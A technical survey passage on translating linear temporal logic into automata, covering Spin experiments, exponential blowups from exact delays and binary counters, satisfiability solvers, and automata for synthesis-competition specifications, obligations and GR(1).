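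Random systems are a weak substitute for real models, though, because almost every combination of a system state and an automaton state is reachable in them. The products with Spot's automata contained 97% of all possible pairs, so the number of product states was almost bound to grow with the size of the automaton. In a real model, many pairs are unreachable, and a checker may not need to explore all the reachable ones. Sebastiani and Tonetta left tests with Spin on real problems to future work.

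### Spin on 838 verification tasks

Blahoudek and colleagues ran such a test in 2014. They took 769 tasks, each a model paired with a formula, from a public collection of realistic model-checking problems. They added three formulas for each of 23 models of mutual exclusion algorithms, for a total of 838 tasks. Five translators, in eight settings, translated the negated formulas, and Spin then searched the product of the model and each automaton. Spin had 30 minutes and 20 GB of memory for each search.

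Translation took less than 0.1 seconds in nearly all cases, and the slowest, by Spin's own translator, took a couple of seconds. The exponential worst case had no practical effect on translation for these tasks.

Blahoudek and colleagues compared the searches by counting the transitions Spin visited rather than by running time, which could vary by more than 300% for a single task because other people were using the same server. For each task they divided the largest count by the smallest. This ratio shows roughly how much longer Spin takes with the worst automaton than with the best.

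At least two automata led to a result in 823 tasks. The choice of automaton made a difference in all but 35 of them. The median ratio was 5.7 in the 731 tasks where the model violated the property and 1.4 in the 92 where the property held. Both groups included ratios above a million.

The larger ratio is partly due to luck. When a model violates a property, Spin can stop at the first counterexample, and how soon it finds one depends on the order in which it tries the transitions. When the property holds, Spin has to search everything it can reach, so these 92 tasks are a better measure of the automaton's quality. For half of them, the worst automaton required at most 40% more work than the best, even though the comparison included Spin's old translator.

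The remaining differences are due to how Spin searches. Spin builds the product as it explores it. Each time it finishes exploring everything reachable from an accepting state, it starts a second search from that state to look for a path back. If there is no counterexample, all these second searches are wasted. An automaton whose accepting states are hard to reach can avoid many of them.

Blahoudek and colleagues demonstrate this with GF a ∧ GF b and a model of the bakery algorithm, a mutual exclusion protocol. a and b each mean that a certain pair of processes is in the critical section at the same time, which never happens. LTL3BA (in its "more deterministic" setting) and Spot both produced three-state automata, which are identical except that a and b are swapped and the starting states differ. LTL3BA's automaton starts in a non-accepting state, and because a and b never hold, the search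 never reaches an accepting state. Spot's starts in an accepting state, so Spin explored the whole product a second time, visiting 190 million transitions instead of 95 million and taking 211 seconds instead of 101. MoDeLLa's automaton had four states, but Spin visited no more transitions with it than with LTL3BA's.

Another example is the property GF a → GF b for Peterson's algorithm, where a means that a process is in its critical section and b that it is in its non-critical section. The property holds. The negation, GF a ∧ FG ¬b, describes a process that keeps being in its critical section but eventually never returns to the non-critical one. Spin's results with five of the automata were:

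| Automaton | States | Non-deterministic states | Product states | Transitions visited | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spot | 3 | 1 | 0.85 million | 2.9 million | 2.3 s |
| Spot, made less deterministic by hand | 3 | 3 | 0.85 million | 2.9 million | 2.4 s |
| LTL2BA | 3 | 3 | 1.58 million | 7.7 million | 6.0 s |
| MoDeLLa | 5 | 2 | 1.58 million | 7.7 million | 6.1 s |
| LTL3BA, with simulation | 3 | 3 | 2.30 million | 15.6 million | 12.1 s |

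All five automata stay in an initial state until they guess that b has become false for good. The automata from LTL2BA and LTL3BA can guess this whenever b is false, and b is false in most states of the model. Spot's automaton can do so only when a is also true. It still accepts the same words, because a has to occur infinitely often anyway, and the stricter condition keeps most of the model's states out of the second part of the automaton.

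LTL2BA's automaton and LTL3BA's have the same numbers of states, transitions and non-deterministic states. They differ only in that LTL3BA's moves directly to the accepting state when it makes the guess, which doubled the search. Determinism hardly mattered here. The version of Spot's automaton with more choices performed almost as well as the original.

Blahoudek and colleagues conclude that the best automaton depends on its purpose. When Spin is confirming that a property holds, it helps if accepting states are hard to reach and the transitions leading to them have strict conditions. When Spin is looking for an error, it helps if accepting states are easy to reach and accepting cycles are short. An engineer who is still debugging a system may therefore want a different automaton from one who expects the final check to succeed.

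These recommendations are specific to Spin's kind of search. A checker that looks for strongly connected components, such as Spot, does not start a second search at accepting states, so their position on a cycle matters less. The stricter conditions in the Peterson example should help such a checker too, because they make the product smaller.

### Spot since 2025

Spot's developers have since turned much of their attention from model checking to synthesis. In a 2025 talk, Duret-Lutz described synthesis as Spot's new application. Spot 2.14, released that year, mainly added functions for synthesis and finite executions.

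Spot 2.15, released in April 2026, translates many obligations into deterministic automata much faster. *Fast Obligation Translation and Synthesis* (2026) explains that Spot 2.14 first built a non-deterministic Büchi automaton for such a formula, then made it deterministic and minimised it. Spot uses the new method only if the user asks for a deterministic automaton, so the method mainly helps synthesis rather than the kind of model checking that Blahoudek and colleagues tested.

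The same release removed Spot's testing automata, which react only when a proposition changes its value. In 2014, Duret-Lutz had called them promising for verification. According to the release notes, the code was poorly tested and no longer worth maintaining.

Spot 2.16, released in September 2026, added an optional simplification of formulas before translation. It uses facts that must be true in one part of a formula to shorten another. For example, it reduces a ∧ (¬a ∨ F b) to a ∧ F b. Spot can also run several translators on a formula and keep the smallest automaton, since no translator produces the smallest one every time. The release notes for 2.15 and 2.16 don't include new totals for the 184 formulas.

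Spot 2.16 also made deadlines easier to write by raising the largest bound allowed in operators such as F[0..1000] q from 254 to 65,534. This formula means that q holds now or within the next 1,000 steps. The notation is short, but it does not shrink the automaton. With steps of 1 ms, the old limit was too low for a 1-second deadline. The new limit is enough for 10 seconds but not for the lung ventilator's 15 minutes.

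## Formulas whose smallest automaton is exponential: counters and consistency checks

For some formulas, even the smallest automaton is exponential in the length of the formula, so no translator can avoid the blowup. A simple example is the exact delay mentioned among the industrial requirements, "q holds exactly k steps after every p". In LTL this is G(p → X^k q), where X^k stands for k X operators in a row, so the formula has k + 4 symbols.

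### An exact delay and its negation

Every Büchi automaton for G(p → X^k q) has at least 2^k states. The proof uses executions in which q is false in the first k states. Since p can hold in any subset of those states, there are 2^k possible beginnings. Each beginning has a matching continuation, in which q holds exactly k steps after each p and at no other time, and p never holds again. A beginning followed by its matching continuation satisfies the formula, so the automaton has an accepting run on it.

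If the runs for two different beginnings were in the same automaton state after k steps, a run could follow one of them up to that state and the other from there on. The automaton would then also accept each beginning with the other's continuation. One of these combinations violates the formula, because one beginning contains a p that the other lacks, and the other's continuation has no q at the right distance from it. Each beginning must therefore lead to a different state. An automaton with exactly 2^k states is also sufficient, with each state recording in which of the last k steps p held.

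The negation, F(p ∧ X^k ¬q), needs exactly k + 2 states, for the same reason as a missed deadline of k steps. The automaton guesses which p will go unanswered and counts k steps from there, so it doesn't have to track any other p.

For k = 20, the formula needs 1,048,576 states, while its negation, which a model checker translates, needs 22. For the property F(p ∧ X^k q), which requires q to hold exactly k steps after p at least once, the negation needs the large automaton, so the model checker has to build it. Model checking usually avoids the large automaton because most requirements, like most of those in the 1999 survey, describe what must always hold.

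Other uses of a requirement do not negate it. If an exact delay is an assumption, for example that a sensor always answers after k steps, the formula that the checker translates includes it without negation. A program that monitors a running system cannot guess which p will go unanswered, so it needs a deterministic automaton, which has at least 2^k states even for the negation. The program can still be small, because it can store the last k values of p in k bits instead of listing all the states. A consistency check also uses the requirements as written.

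### A binary counter in temporal logic

Exact delays can force an execution to run through all the binary numbers of a given length. Rozier and Vardi (2007), in *LTL satisfiability checking*, used such formulas to test translators. In the basic version, the proposition b carries the bits, one per step with the least significant first, and m marks where each number begins. For numbers of n bits, the formula makes four demands:

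1. m holds at the first step and then at every n-th step.
2. The first n bits are 0.
3. If the first bit of a number is 0, it is 1 in the next number, and the other bits stay the same.
4. If the first bit is 1, all bits up to and including the first 0 flip in the next number, and the others stay the same.

For n = 3, b takes the values 000, 100, 010, 110, 001, 101, 011, 111 and then starts again. No other execution satisfies the formula, and this one repeats only after n · 2^n steps. The automaton can't be in the same state at two different points of the cycle, because different inputs must follow. The smallest automaton is therefore a loop of n · 2^n states. Rozier and Vardi count one more, for a separate initial state.

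The length of the formula grows quadratically with n if the X operators are not nested and linearly if they are. In the nested version that Duret-Lutz gives, each additional bit adds 16 symbols:

| Bits | Symbols in the formula | States in the smallest automaton |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 114 | 24 |
| 5 | 146 | 160 |
| 10 | 226 | 10,240 |
| 20 | 386 | 20,971,520 |

Rozier and Vardi tested the translators that were publicly available in 2006, allowing four hours per formula. Only a few got past n = 8, where the smallest automaton has 2,048 states. The translators produced automata of similar size, but their running times differed enormously. Rozier and Vardi conclude that developers had paid too much attention to the size of the automata and too little to running time.

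Duret-Lutz later repeated the test with a limit of 15 minutes. He plots results only for LTL2BA, LTL3BA and several versions of Spot, because the other translators failed by n = 4, some of them at n = 1. The smallest automaton for n = 4 has only 64 states, so those translators failed long before the size of the automaton became a problem. Rewriting the formula before translation, which helps a lot with ordinary formulas, only made the tools slower here.

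### Requirements that have to hold together

Rozier and Vardi wanted large formulas because they were studying satisfiability checking. A requirement that no execution can satisfy contains a mistake, and so does one that every execution satisfies, such as G(a → F b) when b is a condition that is always true. In a set of requirements, a contradiction may appear only when all of them are taken together, as with these three:

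- G(r → X g): every request gets a grant in the next state.
- G(g → X ¬g): there are never two grants in a row.
- F(r ∧ X r): at some point, two requests come in a row.

Any two of them are compatible, but no execution satisfies all three. A tool therefore has to check the whole conjunction.

An ordinary model checker can test whether a formula φ is satisfiable by using a universal model, one in which every execution is possible. The engineer asks whether all executions of this model satisfy ¬φ, and any counterexample is an execution that satisfies φ. Since the checker negates the property it is given, it translates φ itself into an automaton.

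The automaton can be exponentially large even for the most common kind of requirement. If a specification has n response properties, each with its own request and response, the automaton needs at least 2^n states, by the same argument as for the exact delay, because it has to record which requests are still unanswered. Ten such properties make a formula of 59 symbols and an automaton of at least 1,024 states, although a model checker that takes them one at a time needs only a two-state automaton for each. The largest Bosch component in the study by Post and Hoenicke had 81 requirements. If all were independent response properties, the automaton would have about 2 × 10^24 states.

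But a satisfiability checker can stop at the first satisfying execution, without building the whole automaton. For a set of response properties, this can be an execution in which no request ever occurs, and a search that builds states as it goes finds it almost at once. The search can't stop early on the counter formula, because the only satisfying execution passes through every state of the smallest automaton. A contradictory set of properties can be just as hard, because the search has to rule out every possible execution.

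### Explicit and symbolic tools compared

Rozier and Vardi combined each translator with Spin, which searched the finished automaton. They call these tools explicit because the tools list the automaton's states. For comparison, they ran three symbolic model checkers, Cadence SMV, NuSMV and SAL-SMC, which describe the states with logical formulas. Besides the counters, they tested eight families of formulas that grow in size, and random formulas with one to three propositions, in sets of 250.

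For F p₁ ∧ … ∧ F pₙ, none of the explicit tools got beyond n = 10. Spot translated the formula for n = 9 in 2.88 seconds into an automaton with 20,195 transitions and 514 states, two more than the minimum. Spin then crashed while compiling it. For the left-nested formula (…(p₁ U p₂) U …) U pₙ, the explicit tools failed before n = 10, while Cadence SMV and NuSMV reached n = 20. On random formulas with two propositions, most translators failed before length 60. Spot and LTL2BA handled about 150 symbols, and Cadence SMV and NuSMV handled more than 200 within a few seconds.

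Every explicit tool also gave at least one wrong answer, whereas the symbolic tools gave none in many thousands of tests. However, one symbolic tool, SAL-SMC, could not get past n = 8 on any of the counters. Spot beat all three symbolic tools on one version of the counter, which had a third proposition for the carry bit and nested X operators.

Overall, Rozier and Vardi found the symbolic approach clearly superior for satisfiability checking, but they did not extend this conclusion to model checking in general. An earlier comparison had found that explicitly built automata worked better inside a symbolic model checker, but its formulas were mostly small and took almost no time to translate.

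### Encoding the automaton instead of listing its states

*Another Look at LTL Modulo Theory over Finite and Infinite Traces* (Bombardelli, Cimatti and colleagues) describes the current form of the symbolic construction. The construction introduces one Boolean variable for each subformula that begins with X and one for each "until". F and G also count as "until", since both abbreviate formulas that contain it.

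The exact delay G(p → XXX q) needs three variables for its X operators. x₁ means that q will hold in the next state, x₂ that it will hold in two steps, and x₃ that it will hold in three. The following constraints connect them:

- x₃ is true now exactly when x₂ is true in the next state.
- x₂ is true now exactly when x₁ is true in the next state.
- x₁ is true now exactly when q is true in the next state.
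- Whenever p is true, x₃ is true.

A fourth variable handles the G, which makes the last constraint apply at every step. The variables x₁ to x₃ have eight combinations of values, one for each set of outstanding obligations, but the tool never lists them. Lengthening the delay by one step doubles the number of combinations but adds only one variable and one constraint. A delay of 20 steps takes 21 variables instead of about a million states.

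An "until" also needs a fairness constraint, so that it cannot remain outstanding forever without its right-hand side holding. The constraint requires that, at infinitely many steps, either the "until" is not outstanding or its right-hand side holds.

Writing down this encoding takes time linear in the length of the formula, which leaves the exponential work to the search. The tools in Rozier and Vardi's test search with binary decision diagrams (BDDs), which represent a set of states as a graph of yes-or-no decisions about the variables and store identical parts only once. The tools start with all states and repeatedly remove those from which no execution can continue forever while meeting the fairness constraints. If a state that satisfies the formula remains, the formula is satisfiable.

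Rozier and Vardi report that explicit tools slow down badly once an automaton exceeds about 1,000 states, while BDD tools routinely handle BDDs with hundreds of thousands or even millions of nodes. But a BDD can also become exponentially large. Its size depends heavily on the order of its variables, and finding the best order is NP-hard.

### Solvers since 2011

In *A Multi-Encoding Approach for LTL Symbolic Satisfiability Checking* (2011), Rozier and Vardi tried 30 versions of the encoding. They changed the order of the variables, for example, or weakened "exactly when" in the constraints to "only if". No version was best for all formulas, and they could not predict which would be best for a given one. Their tool, PANDA, therefore runs several at once and stops when the first one finishes. On the three-proposition counters, Cadence SMV's own encoding reached 10,240 states (n = 10), and PANDA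 reached 491,520 (n = 15).

Later tools replaced BDDs with SAT solvers, which look for values that make a Boolean formula true. *SAT-based Explicit LTL Reasoning* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2015) uses a SAT solver to build an execution one state at a time. The paper's tool, Aalta 2.0, splits the formula into requirements on the present state and requirements on the next one, and treats the next-state requirements as ordinary propositions. Each solution from the SAT solver then gives one state and a list of what the next state must satisfy.

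For G(F b ∧ F c), the first solution might make b true and leave F c for later. The next makes c true and leaves F b for later, and from there Aalta can return to the first state. This loop fulfills both F b and F c, so the formula is satisfiable, and Aalta needs only two states to show it. For GF a ∧ G b ∧ F ¬b, the SAT solver shows that G b prevents ¬b now and must also hold at the next step, so Aalta detects the contradiction after one state.

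Li and colleagues tested it on 7,446 formulas from earlier studies, with 60 seconds for each. The strongest competitor was IC3, a SAT-based algorithm in the model checker nuXmv. These are the numbers of formulas each left unsolved, for some of the families and in total:

| Formulas | IC3 in nuXmv | Aalta 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Binary counters | 65 | 40 |
| Lift controller | 5 | 18 |
| AMBA bus arbiter | 8 | 4 |
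| Buffer controller | 13 | 4 |
| Foraging robots | 0 | 0 |
| All 7,446 formulas | 126 | 79 |

Counter formulas make up about half of the formulas Aalta failed to solve, and every solver in the test left at least 40 counter formulas unsolved. A likely reason is that the satisfying execution is so long. For n = 10, it has 10,240 steps before it repeats, however compactly a tool describes the states. By contrast, Aalta solved all but 26 of the formulas about lifts, arbiters, buffers and robots. Aalta depends heavily on its search heuristics and left 455 formulas unsolved without them. The table counts formulas rather than the requirements in them, so it does not show how large a requirement set Aalta can handle.

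*A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) compares two solvers on 63 requirement sets adapted from NASA and Boeing projects. The requirements are written in a logic where every temporal operator has a time bound. One solver uses a tableau, which breaks the formula down into cases step by step. The other translates the formula for Z3, a general solver for logic and arithmetic. Z3 was faster on some of the sets, possibly because they consist largely of Boolean conditions, which Z3 handles very well. *STLSat* (2026) presents an improved version of the tableau.

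Consistency checks are now also used to catch mistakes by language models. In *LTLGuard*, Andresel, Mateis and colleagues (2026) use models with 4 to 14 billion parameters to translate English requirements into LTL. The satisfiability solver BLACK then checks the formulas together. If they contradict each other, BLACK returns a smaller contradictory subset, which helps the engineer see whether the requirements or the translation are at fault. The language model also receives this subset and tries to correct the formulas. Andresel and colleagues tested the consistency check only on small sets of formulas.

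### Counters in real specifications

Rozier and Vardi chose the counter formulas because rewriting cannot simplify them and because the size of the automaton is known in advance. They did not take the formulas from anyone's requirements. Wolper, who had called the binary counter a pathological case, thought that people specifying programs would hardly ever encounter one.

The requirement collections largely support this. Exact delays are common in the robot specifications written for Spectra, but the delay is a single step, so the automaton needs only two states. The 70 formulas in Andresel and colleagues' main test are mostly safety and response properties. Some have deadlines written with nested X operators, but a deadline needs a much smaller automaton than an exact delay.

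Counting can still enter a requirement set in less obvious ways, such as when the requirements describe how a device works inside. A formula can easily specify an n-bit hardware counter with one proposition per bit by requiring the lowest bit to flip at every step and each other bit to flip when all the lower ones are 1. Starting from zero, this again forces a single execution, which repeats after 2^n steps. In model checking, an engineer would normally put such a counter in the model, where it adds nothing to the formula's automaton. A consistency check has no model, so any counter the requirements describe is part of the formula.

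Deadlines are a more common source of counting. With steps of 1 ms, an automaton for a 1-second deadline must distinguish 1,001 situations: no unanswered request, or one with between 1 and 1,000 steps left. Three such independent deadlines have about a billion combinations. The symbolic encoding avoids listing them, but if the tool first unfolds the deadlines into X operators, it needs about 3,000 Boolean variables where three ten-bit counters would be enough.

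## Specifications from the synthesis competition, where the automaton must be deterministic

Like a consistency check, a synthesis tool has to take all the requirements together and without negation. Most synthesis methods also need a deterministic automaton, which can be exponentially larger than a nondeterministic one for the same formula. The Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP), an annual contest for such tools, has collected hundreds of LTL specifications that can be used to test how much this difference in size matters.

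### Why the automaton must not guess

A synthesis tool has to solve a game in which the environment chooses the inputs at each step and the controller chooses the outputs. The game's positions are the states of an automaton for the specification.

The formula G p ∨ F ¬p, where p is an input, holds on every execution, so the controller should always win. But a nondeterministic automaton may branch at the start, with one branch checking G p and the other F ¬p, and the controller would have to choose a branch before seeing the environment's moves. The environment could then make p false if the controller chose G p, or keep p true forever if it chose F ¬p, and the controller would lose. A deterministic automaton has only one run on each execution, so the controller doesn't have to make this choice.

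Probabilistic model checking computes how likely a randomly behaving system is to satisfy a formula. Nondeterminism is a problem here too, because the automaton's guesses, unlike the system's steps, have no probabilities. Blahoudek, Křetínský and Strejček, in *Comparison of LTL to Deterministic Rabin Automata Translators*, note that most methods for synthesis and probabilistic model checking need a deterministic automaton, usually for the formula itself rather than its negation.

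The formula G p₁ ∨ … ∨ G pₙ, mentioned earlier, shows why a deterministic automaton can need many more states. A nondeterministic automaton needs n + 1 states because it can guess at the start which proposition will hold forever. A deterministic automaton has to track which propositions have held at every step so far. For n = 3, it starts with the set {1, 2, 3}. If p₂ is false at the first step, it moves to {1, 3}, and if p₁ is false later, it moves to {3}. The run ends when no propositions are left.

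Any non-empty set can occur, and no two sets can share a state. If, for example, only one of them contains 2, an execution that continues with only p₂ true satisfies the formula in one case and violates it in the other. The automaton therefore needs 2^n − 1 states, or 2^n if it also has a state for failed runs. For n = 9, all eight combinations of tools that Blahoudek and colleagues tried produced automata with 512 or 513 states.

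Determinization does something similar for any nondeterministic automaton, because it has to track all the states the automaton could be in. If a formula of size n leads to 2^n states, there are 2^(2^n) sets of states, or about four billion for n = 5, so the worst case is doubly exponential.

Some formulas do reach the worst case. *Fast Obligation Translation and Synthesis* includes one adapted from Kupferman and Rosenberg. It describes a list of n-letter words over a and b, followed by a separator and one more word that must already be in the list. A nondeterministic automaton can guess which word in the list will match and remember only that one, but a deterministic automaton has to remember which of the 2^n possible words were in the list. For a related formula with n = 3, Spot's nondeterministic automaton has 1,381 states and the smallest deterministic one has 6,207.

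### How much determinization adds to published formulas

Blahoudek and colleagues translated 67 formulas from the pattern catalogue and a collection of model-checking problems. For 36 of them, the only method available was to build a Büchi automaton with an ordinary translator and pass it to a determinization program, ltl2dstar. The choice of translator made an enormous difference:

| Translator used first | Total states for 36 formulas | Total time |
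|---|---|---|
| LTL2BA | 135,250 | 102 s |
| LTL→NBA | 34,985 | 26 s |
| LTL3BA | 33,927 | 17 s |
| LTL3BA, more deterministic | 2,768 | 1.0 s |
| Spot | 386 | 1.6 s |

With Spot, the deterministic automata average 11 states, so most of these formulas are far from the worst case. With LTL2BA, the deterministic automata have 350 times as many states in total. In the earlier test on 184 published formulas, LTL2BA's nondeterministic automata had only 1.5 times as many states as Spot's, so determinization seems to magnify small inefficiencies in the nondeterministic automaton.

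Even Spot produced large automata for strong fairness. For two conditions of the form GF p → GF q, the resulting automaton had 4,307 states with Spot and 11,324 with LTL2BA. LTL3DRA, which builds a deterministic automaton directly from the formula, produced one with 18 states. At the time, such direct translators accepted only some LTL formulas.

Current tools have extended the direct approach to all of LTL. *SemML 2.0* (Křetínský, Meggendorfer and Prokop, 2026) illustrates this with F a ∧ GF b ∧ FG c. The tool first rewrites FG c as ¬GF ¬c, because F a, GF b and GF ¬c each have a small deterministic Büchi automaton. It then combines the three automata and converts the result into a parity automaton. Each transition of a parity automaton carries a number, and the numbers that occur infinitely often determine whether a run is accepting.

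For this formula, the automaton stays in its first state until a occurs, then moves to a second state and remains there. Transitions in the second state can be numbered 1 if c is false, 2 if b and c are both true, and 3 otherwise. A run is accepting if the lowest number that occurs infinitely often is even. That number is 1 if c is false infinitely often, and 2 if c eventually stays true and b occurs infinitely often. Two states are enough because the tool ignores b and c until a has occurred. Without this optimization, the automaton would have four states.

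### The competition's collection

SYNTCOMP began in 2014 and added LTL specifications in 2016. Jacobs, Pérez and colleagues (2022) explain in *The Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP)* that researchers submit some of the benchmarks and the organisers take others from the literature or generate them. A specification is usually a set of assumptions about the environment and guarantees that the controller must meet. Many are templates with a parameter, such as the number of clients, and the organisers generate larger instances when the existing ones become too easy.

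One template, described in *Natural Synthesis* (2026), is a completion detector. Each client i sets an input fᵢ when it has finished. The controller may switch on its only output, a, when every client has finished since the last time a was on, and it must not withhold a forever. For n clients, this can be written with the following formulas:

- ¬a W fᵢ, for each client
- G(a → X(¬a W fᵢ)), for each client
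- G(G ¬a → (G ¬f₁ ∨ … ∨ G ¬fₙ))

Joined together, they have 18n + 4 symbols. The largest instance in the competition has 27 clients, so 490 symbols, and its controller must record which clients have finished. Suppose two different sets of finished clients, only one of which includes client 5, led to the same state. If all the other clients then finished and client 5 stayed silent, the controller would have to switch on output `a` in one case but not in the other, which it can't do from the same state. It therefore needs at least 2^27 − 1 states, or about 134 million. A deterministic parity automaton for the formula needs at least as many, because a controller can win a parity game by tracking only the current position. A circuit can store the same information in 27 bits.

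Jacobs and colleagues report the lengths of the formulas in characters, including all brackets and the names of the propositions:

| Year | Specifications | Median length | Mean length | Longest | Solved by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 286 | 349 | 682 | 9,358 | 93% |
| 2019 | 346 | 464 | 1,031 | 12,843 | 94% |
| 2020 | 346 | 464 | 1,031 | 12,843 | 98% |
| 2021 | 942 | 896 | 2,031 | 330,512 | 90% |

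With every bracket written out, the response property takes about three characters per symbol, even with one-letter proposition names. The median in 2021 is therefore probably 300 symbols or fewer, compared with five in the 1999 survey. But these lengths partly depend on the parameter values the organisers chose, so they are a better guide to what challenges the tools than to what engineers usually write.

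The collection has kept growing. The 2025 contest used 1,586 specifications, and *Fast Obligation Translation and Synthesis* counts 959 unique ones in 2026. At least 50 specifications were too long for SemML's start script to pass on the command line. Linux limits a single argument to about 130,000 characters, so these formulas are probably longer than that.

There are no automaton sizes for the whole collection, partly because many of the automata are too large to build. When the organisers wanted parity automata for a separate track, Spot could produce only 121 in 2020 and 303 in 2021. Those were small, but they are a poor guide to the sizes of the others. *TempoBench* (2025) uses automata from small instances of arbiters, load balancers and a board game called Chomp. These automata have 7 to 69 states, with a mean of 11.5.

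### Obligations

Some formulas, called obligations, are much easier to determinize. An obligation is any Boolean combination of safety properties, which say that something bad never happens, and guarantees, which say that something good happens at least once. Specifications of the form G a → G b ("if the environment always behaves, so does the controller") are obligations because they are equivalent to F ¬a ∨ G b. The response property G(p → F q) is not an obligation, because requests and responses can alternate forever.

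At least 262 of the 959 competition specifications (27%) are obligations, according to *Fast Obligation Translation and Synthesis*. Another 401 are not, and Spot could not classify the remaining 296, mostly because it ran out of time or the formula was too complex. The share could be anywhere from 27% to 58%. Obligations also make up 40 of the 55 pattern templates and 16 of the 25 formulas that Somenzi and Bloem collected. The share of templates overstates how often people need only an obligation, since the most frequent property in the 1999 survey was the response property, which is not an obligation.

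An example from the paper is G(i₁ ∨ X i₂) ↔ G o, where i₁ and i₂ are inputs and o is an output. The controller must keep o true forever exactly if, at every step, i₁ holds or i₂ holds at the next step. The deterministic automaton has six states:

| Situation | States | Accepting |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side has failed | 2 | yes |
| Only the right side, G o, has failed | 2 | no |
| Only the left side has failed | 1 | no |
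| Both sides have failed | 1 | yes |

While the left side is intact, the automaton needs two states to record whether i₂ is required at the next step. A side that has failed can never recover, so each run eventually stays in one of the four situations, and only that situation determines whether the run is accepting. Such an automaton is called weak, meaning that no cycle contains both accepting and rejecting states.

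Weak deterministic automata can be minimized in polynomial time, whereas minimizing deterministic Büchi automata in general is NP-hard. For finite words, a tool obtains the unique smallest deterministic automaton by merging states that accept the same continuations. The same method works for a weak automaton once the tool has decided which states outside all cycles should count as accepting. This decision doesn't change which executions the automaton accepts.

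The game is also easier to solve. A tool can start with the groups of states that no run can leave and work backwards to determine who wins from each state, in time linear in the size of the game. In the example, the controller wins by keeping o true until the left side fails and then making o false.

### Storing the automaton as a decision diagram

The number of propositions is a problem as well as the number of states, because an automaton over k propositions must define what happens in each state for 2^k possible inputs. One specification in the 2021 contest had 70 input propositions.

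Spot 2.15 stores the transitions of automata for obligations in multi-terminal binary decision diagrams, whose endpoints give the next state. For G p₁ ∨ G p₂, the diagram for state {1, 2} first tests p₁. If p₁ is true, it tests p₂ and leads to {1, 2} if p₂ is true and {1} if not. If p₁ is false, it also tests p₂ and leads to {2} if p₂ is true and failure if not. The diagram for state {2} is identical to this last test, so the two states can share it. Spot builds the diagrams directly from the formula, without first making a nondeterministic automaton.

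The diagrams make transitions more compact but do not reduce the number of states. The completion detector's 134 million states would still be a problem even if the detector were an obligation.

Duret-Lutz, De Giacomo and their coauthors tested the translation on 494 formulas, with a limit of 60 seconds each. Of these, 310 were instances of 17 formula families, 76 came from the literature and 108 from the competition. On the formula families, the new method was usually faster than Spot's old one and two other translators, often by a factor of ten or more. The exceptions were the two families with doubly exponential automata, where the old method was faster because it did less work at each step of determinization. The 76 formulas from the literature were fairly easy for all the tools. On the competition formulas, the new method was a clear improvement, and minimizing the automata added almost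 no time.

In tests on the 108 competition specifications, the new translation also helped Spot's synthesis tool, ltlsynt, decide faster whether a controller exists. Solving the game directly on the diagrams helped more, because the tool no longer has to list the transitions one by one. It can also stop as soon as it knows who wins from the initial state.

These 108 formulas are only 11% of the collection. To apply the method, Spot must recognise an obligation from the formula's syntax, and apart from two trivial cases, it can't do this for any other specification. The method could also help with the other obligations among the 262, since every obligation has an equivalent formula with the right syntax, but someone would first have to find that formula.

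### Parts with separate outputs

A synthesis tool cannot in general combine controllers built for separate requirements, but it can if the requirements concern different outputs. For G(r₁ → F g₁) ∧ G(r₂ → F g₂), one controller can set g₁ and another g₂, and the two can run in parallel without conflict. Adding G ¬(g₁ ∧ g₂), which forbids simultaneous grants, connects the two outputs, so the tool has to handle the whole specification at once.

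Splitting a set of response properties with separate outputs gives one two-state automaton per property instead of a single exponentially large one. *Improvements to ltlsynt* (Renkin, Duret-Lutz and colleagues, 2022) describes how ltlsynt looks for parts of a specification that can be separated this way, finds a strategy for each, and combines the strategies only when it writes the final circuit, where they may share components.

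Splitting can also separate easy parts from hard ones. *Fast Obligation Translation and Synthesis* lists 15 competition specifications that Spot does not recognise as obligations, but in which at least one part is an obligation after splitting. They include kitchen timers, smart-home controllers and the logic of a game, whose specification has four parts, three of which are obligations.

### The AMBA bus arbiter and GR(1)

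The specification of an arbiter is typical of those that a tool cannot split. AMBA, a standard from the chip designer ARM for connecting the components of a chip, includes a bus shared by up to 16 masters, such as processors. An arbiter decides which master may use the bus. Roderick Bloem and colleagues synthesized this arbiter from a temporal specification in 2007, and it has been a standard example since.

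Several rules apply to each master. In simplified form, with rᵢ for a request by master i, lᵢ for a request to lock the bus, gᵢ for a grant and mᵢ for "master i has the bus", they are:

| Rule | Formula | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
| A master asks for a lock only while requesting the bus (assumption) | G(lᵢ → rᵢ) | 4 |
| When the bus is ready, the grant determines who has it next | G(ready → (gᵢ ↔ X mᵢ)) | 7 |
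| No new grant without a request | G(¬gᵢ → (¬gᵢ W rᵢ)) | 8 |
| A master that keeps requesting eventually gets the bus | GF(¬rᵢ ∨ mᵢ) | 6 |

With the connectives that join them, this is about 29 symbols per master, or about 460 for 16 masters, not counting the rules for locked transfers and bursts. The formula grows linearly with the number of masters, but the automaton grows faster, because enforcing the third rule requires its state to record which masters were neither requesting nor granted at the previous step. One master is exempt because it gets the bus by default, so with 16 masters this rule alone produces 2^15 = 32,768 possibilities.

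Piterman, Pnueli and Sa'ar introduced a restricted form of LTL in 2006 that avoids building this automaton. It is called GR(1), for "generalized reactivity of rank 1". A GR(1) specification can contain conditions on the initial state, rules that relate each state to the next, and fairness conditions in the form

(GF a₁ ∧ … ∧ GF aₘ) → (GF b₁ ∧ … ∧ GF bₙ)

The arbiter's specification assumes, among other things, that the bus is ready infinitely often, and its goals include the fourth rule for each master. Each position of the game is a possible combination of signal values, so the third rule can be checked by comparing one position with the next, without additional memory.

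Other requirements need helper variables. For G(r → F g), the engineer or the tool adds a bit that is true while a request is waiting and requires the bit to be false infinitely often. A burst of four transfers needs a small counter. The helper variables store a small deterministic automaton for each requirement in a few bits, so no determinization is necessary. An engineer can therefore use GR(1) for the 52 pattern formulas that Maoz and Ringert found to have a deterministic Büchi automaton.

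For each goal, the algorithm computes the positions from which the controller can either reach that goal or stay where some assumption fails from then on. It then discards positions from which the controller could reach the goal but not continue to the next one, and repeats this until nothing changes. The controller works through the goals in turn, so it only needs to store the values of the signals and helper variables and which goal comes next.

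The number of operations on sets of positions is at most polynomial in the number of positions. The number of positions is still exponential in the number of signals, but decision diagrams can often store the sets compactly. *Fast Obligation Translation and Synthesis* names two major successes in synthesis, GR(1) and a version of LTL for finite executions.

### How many specifications the tools solve

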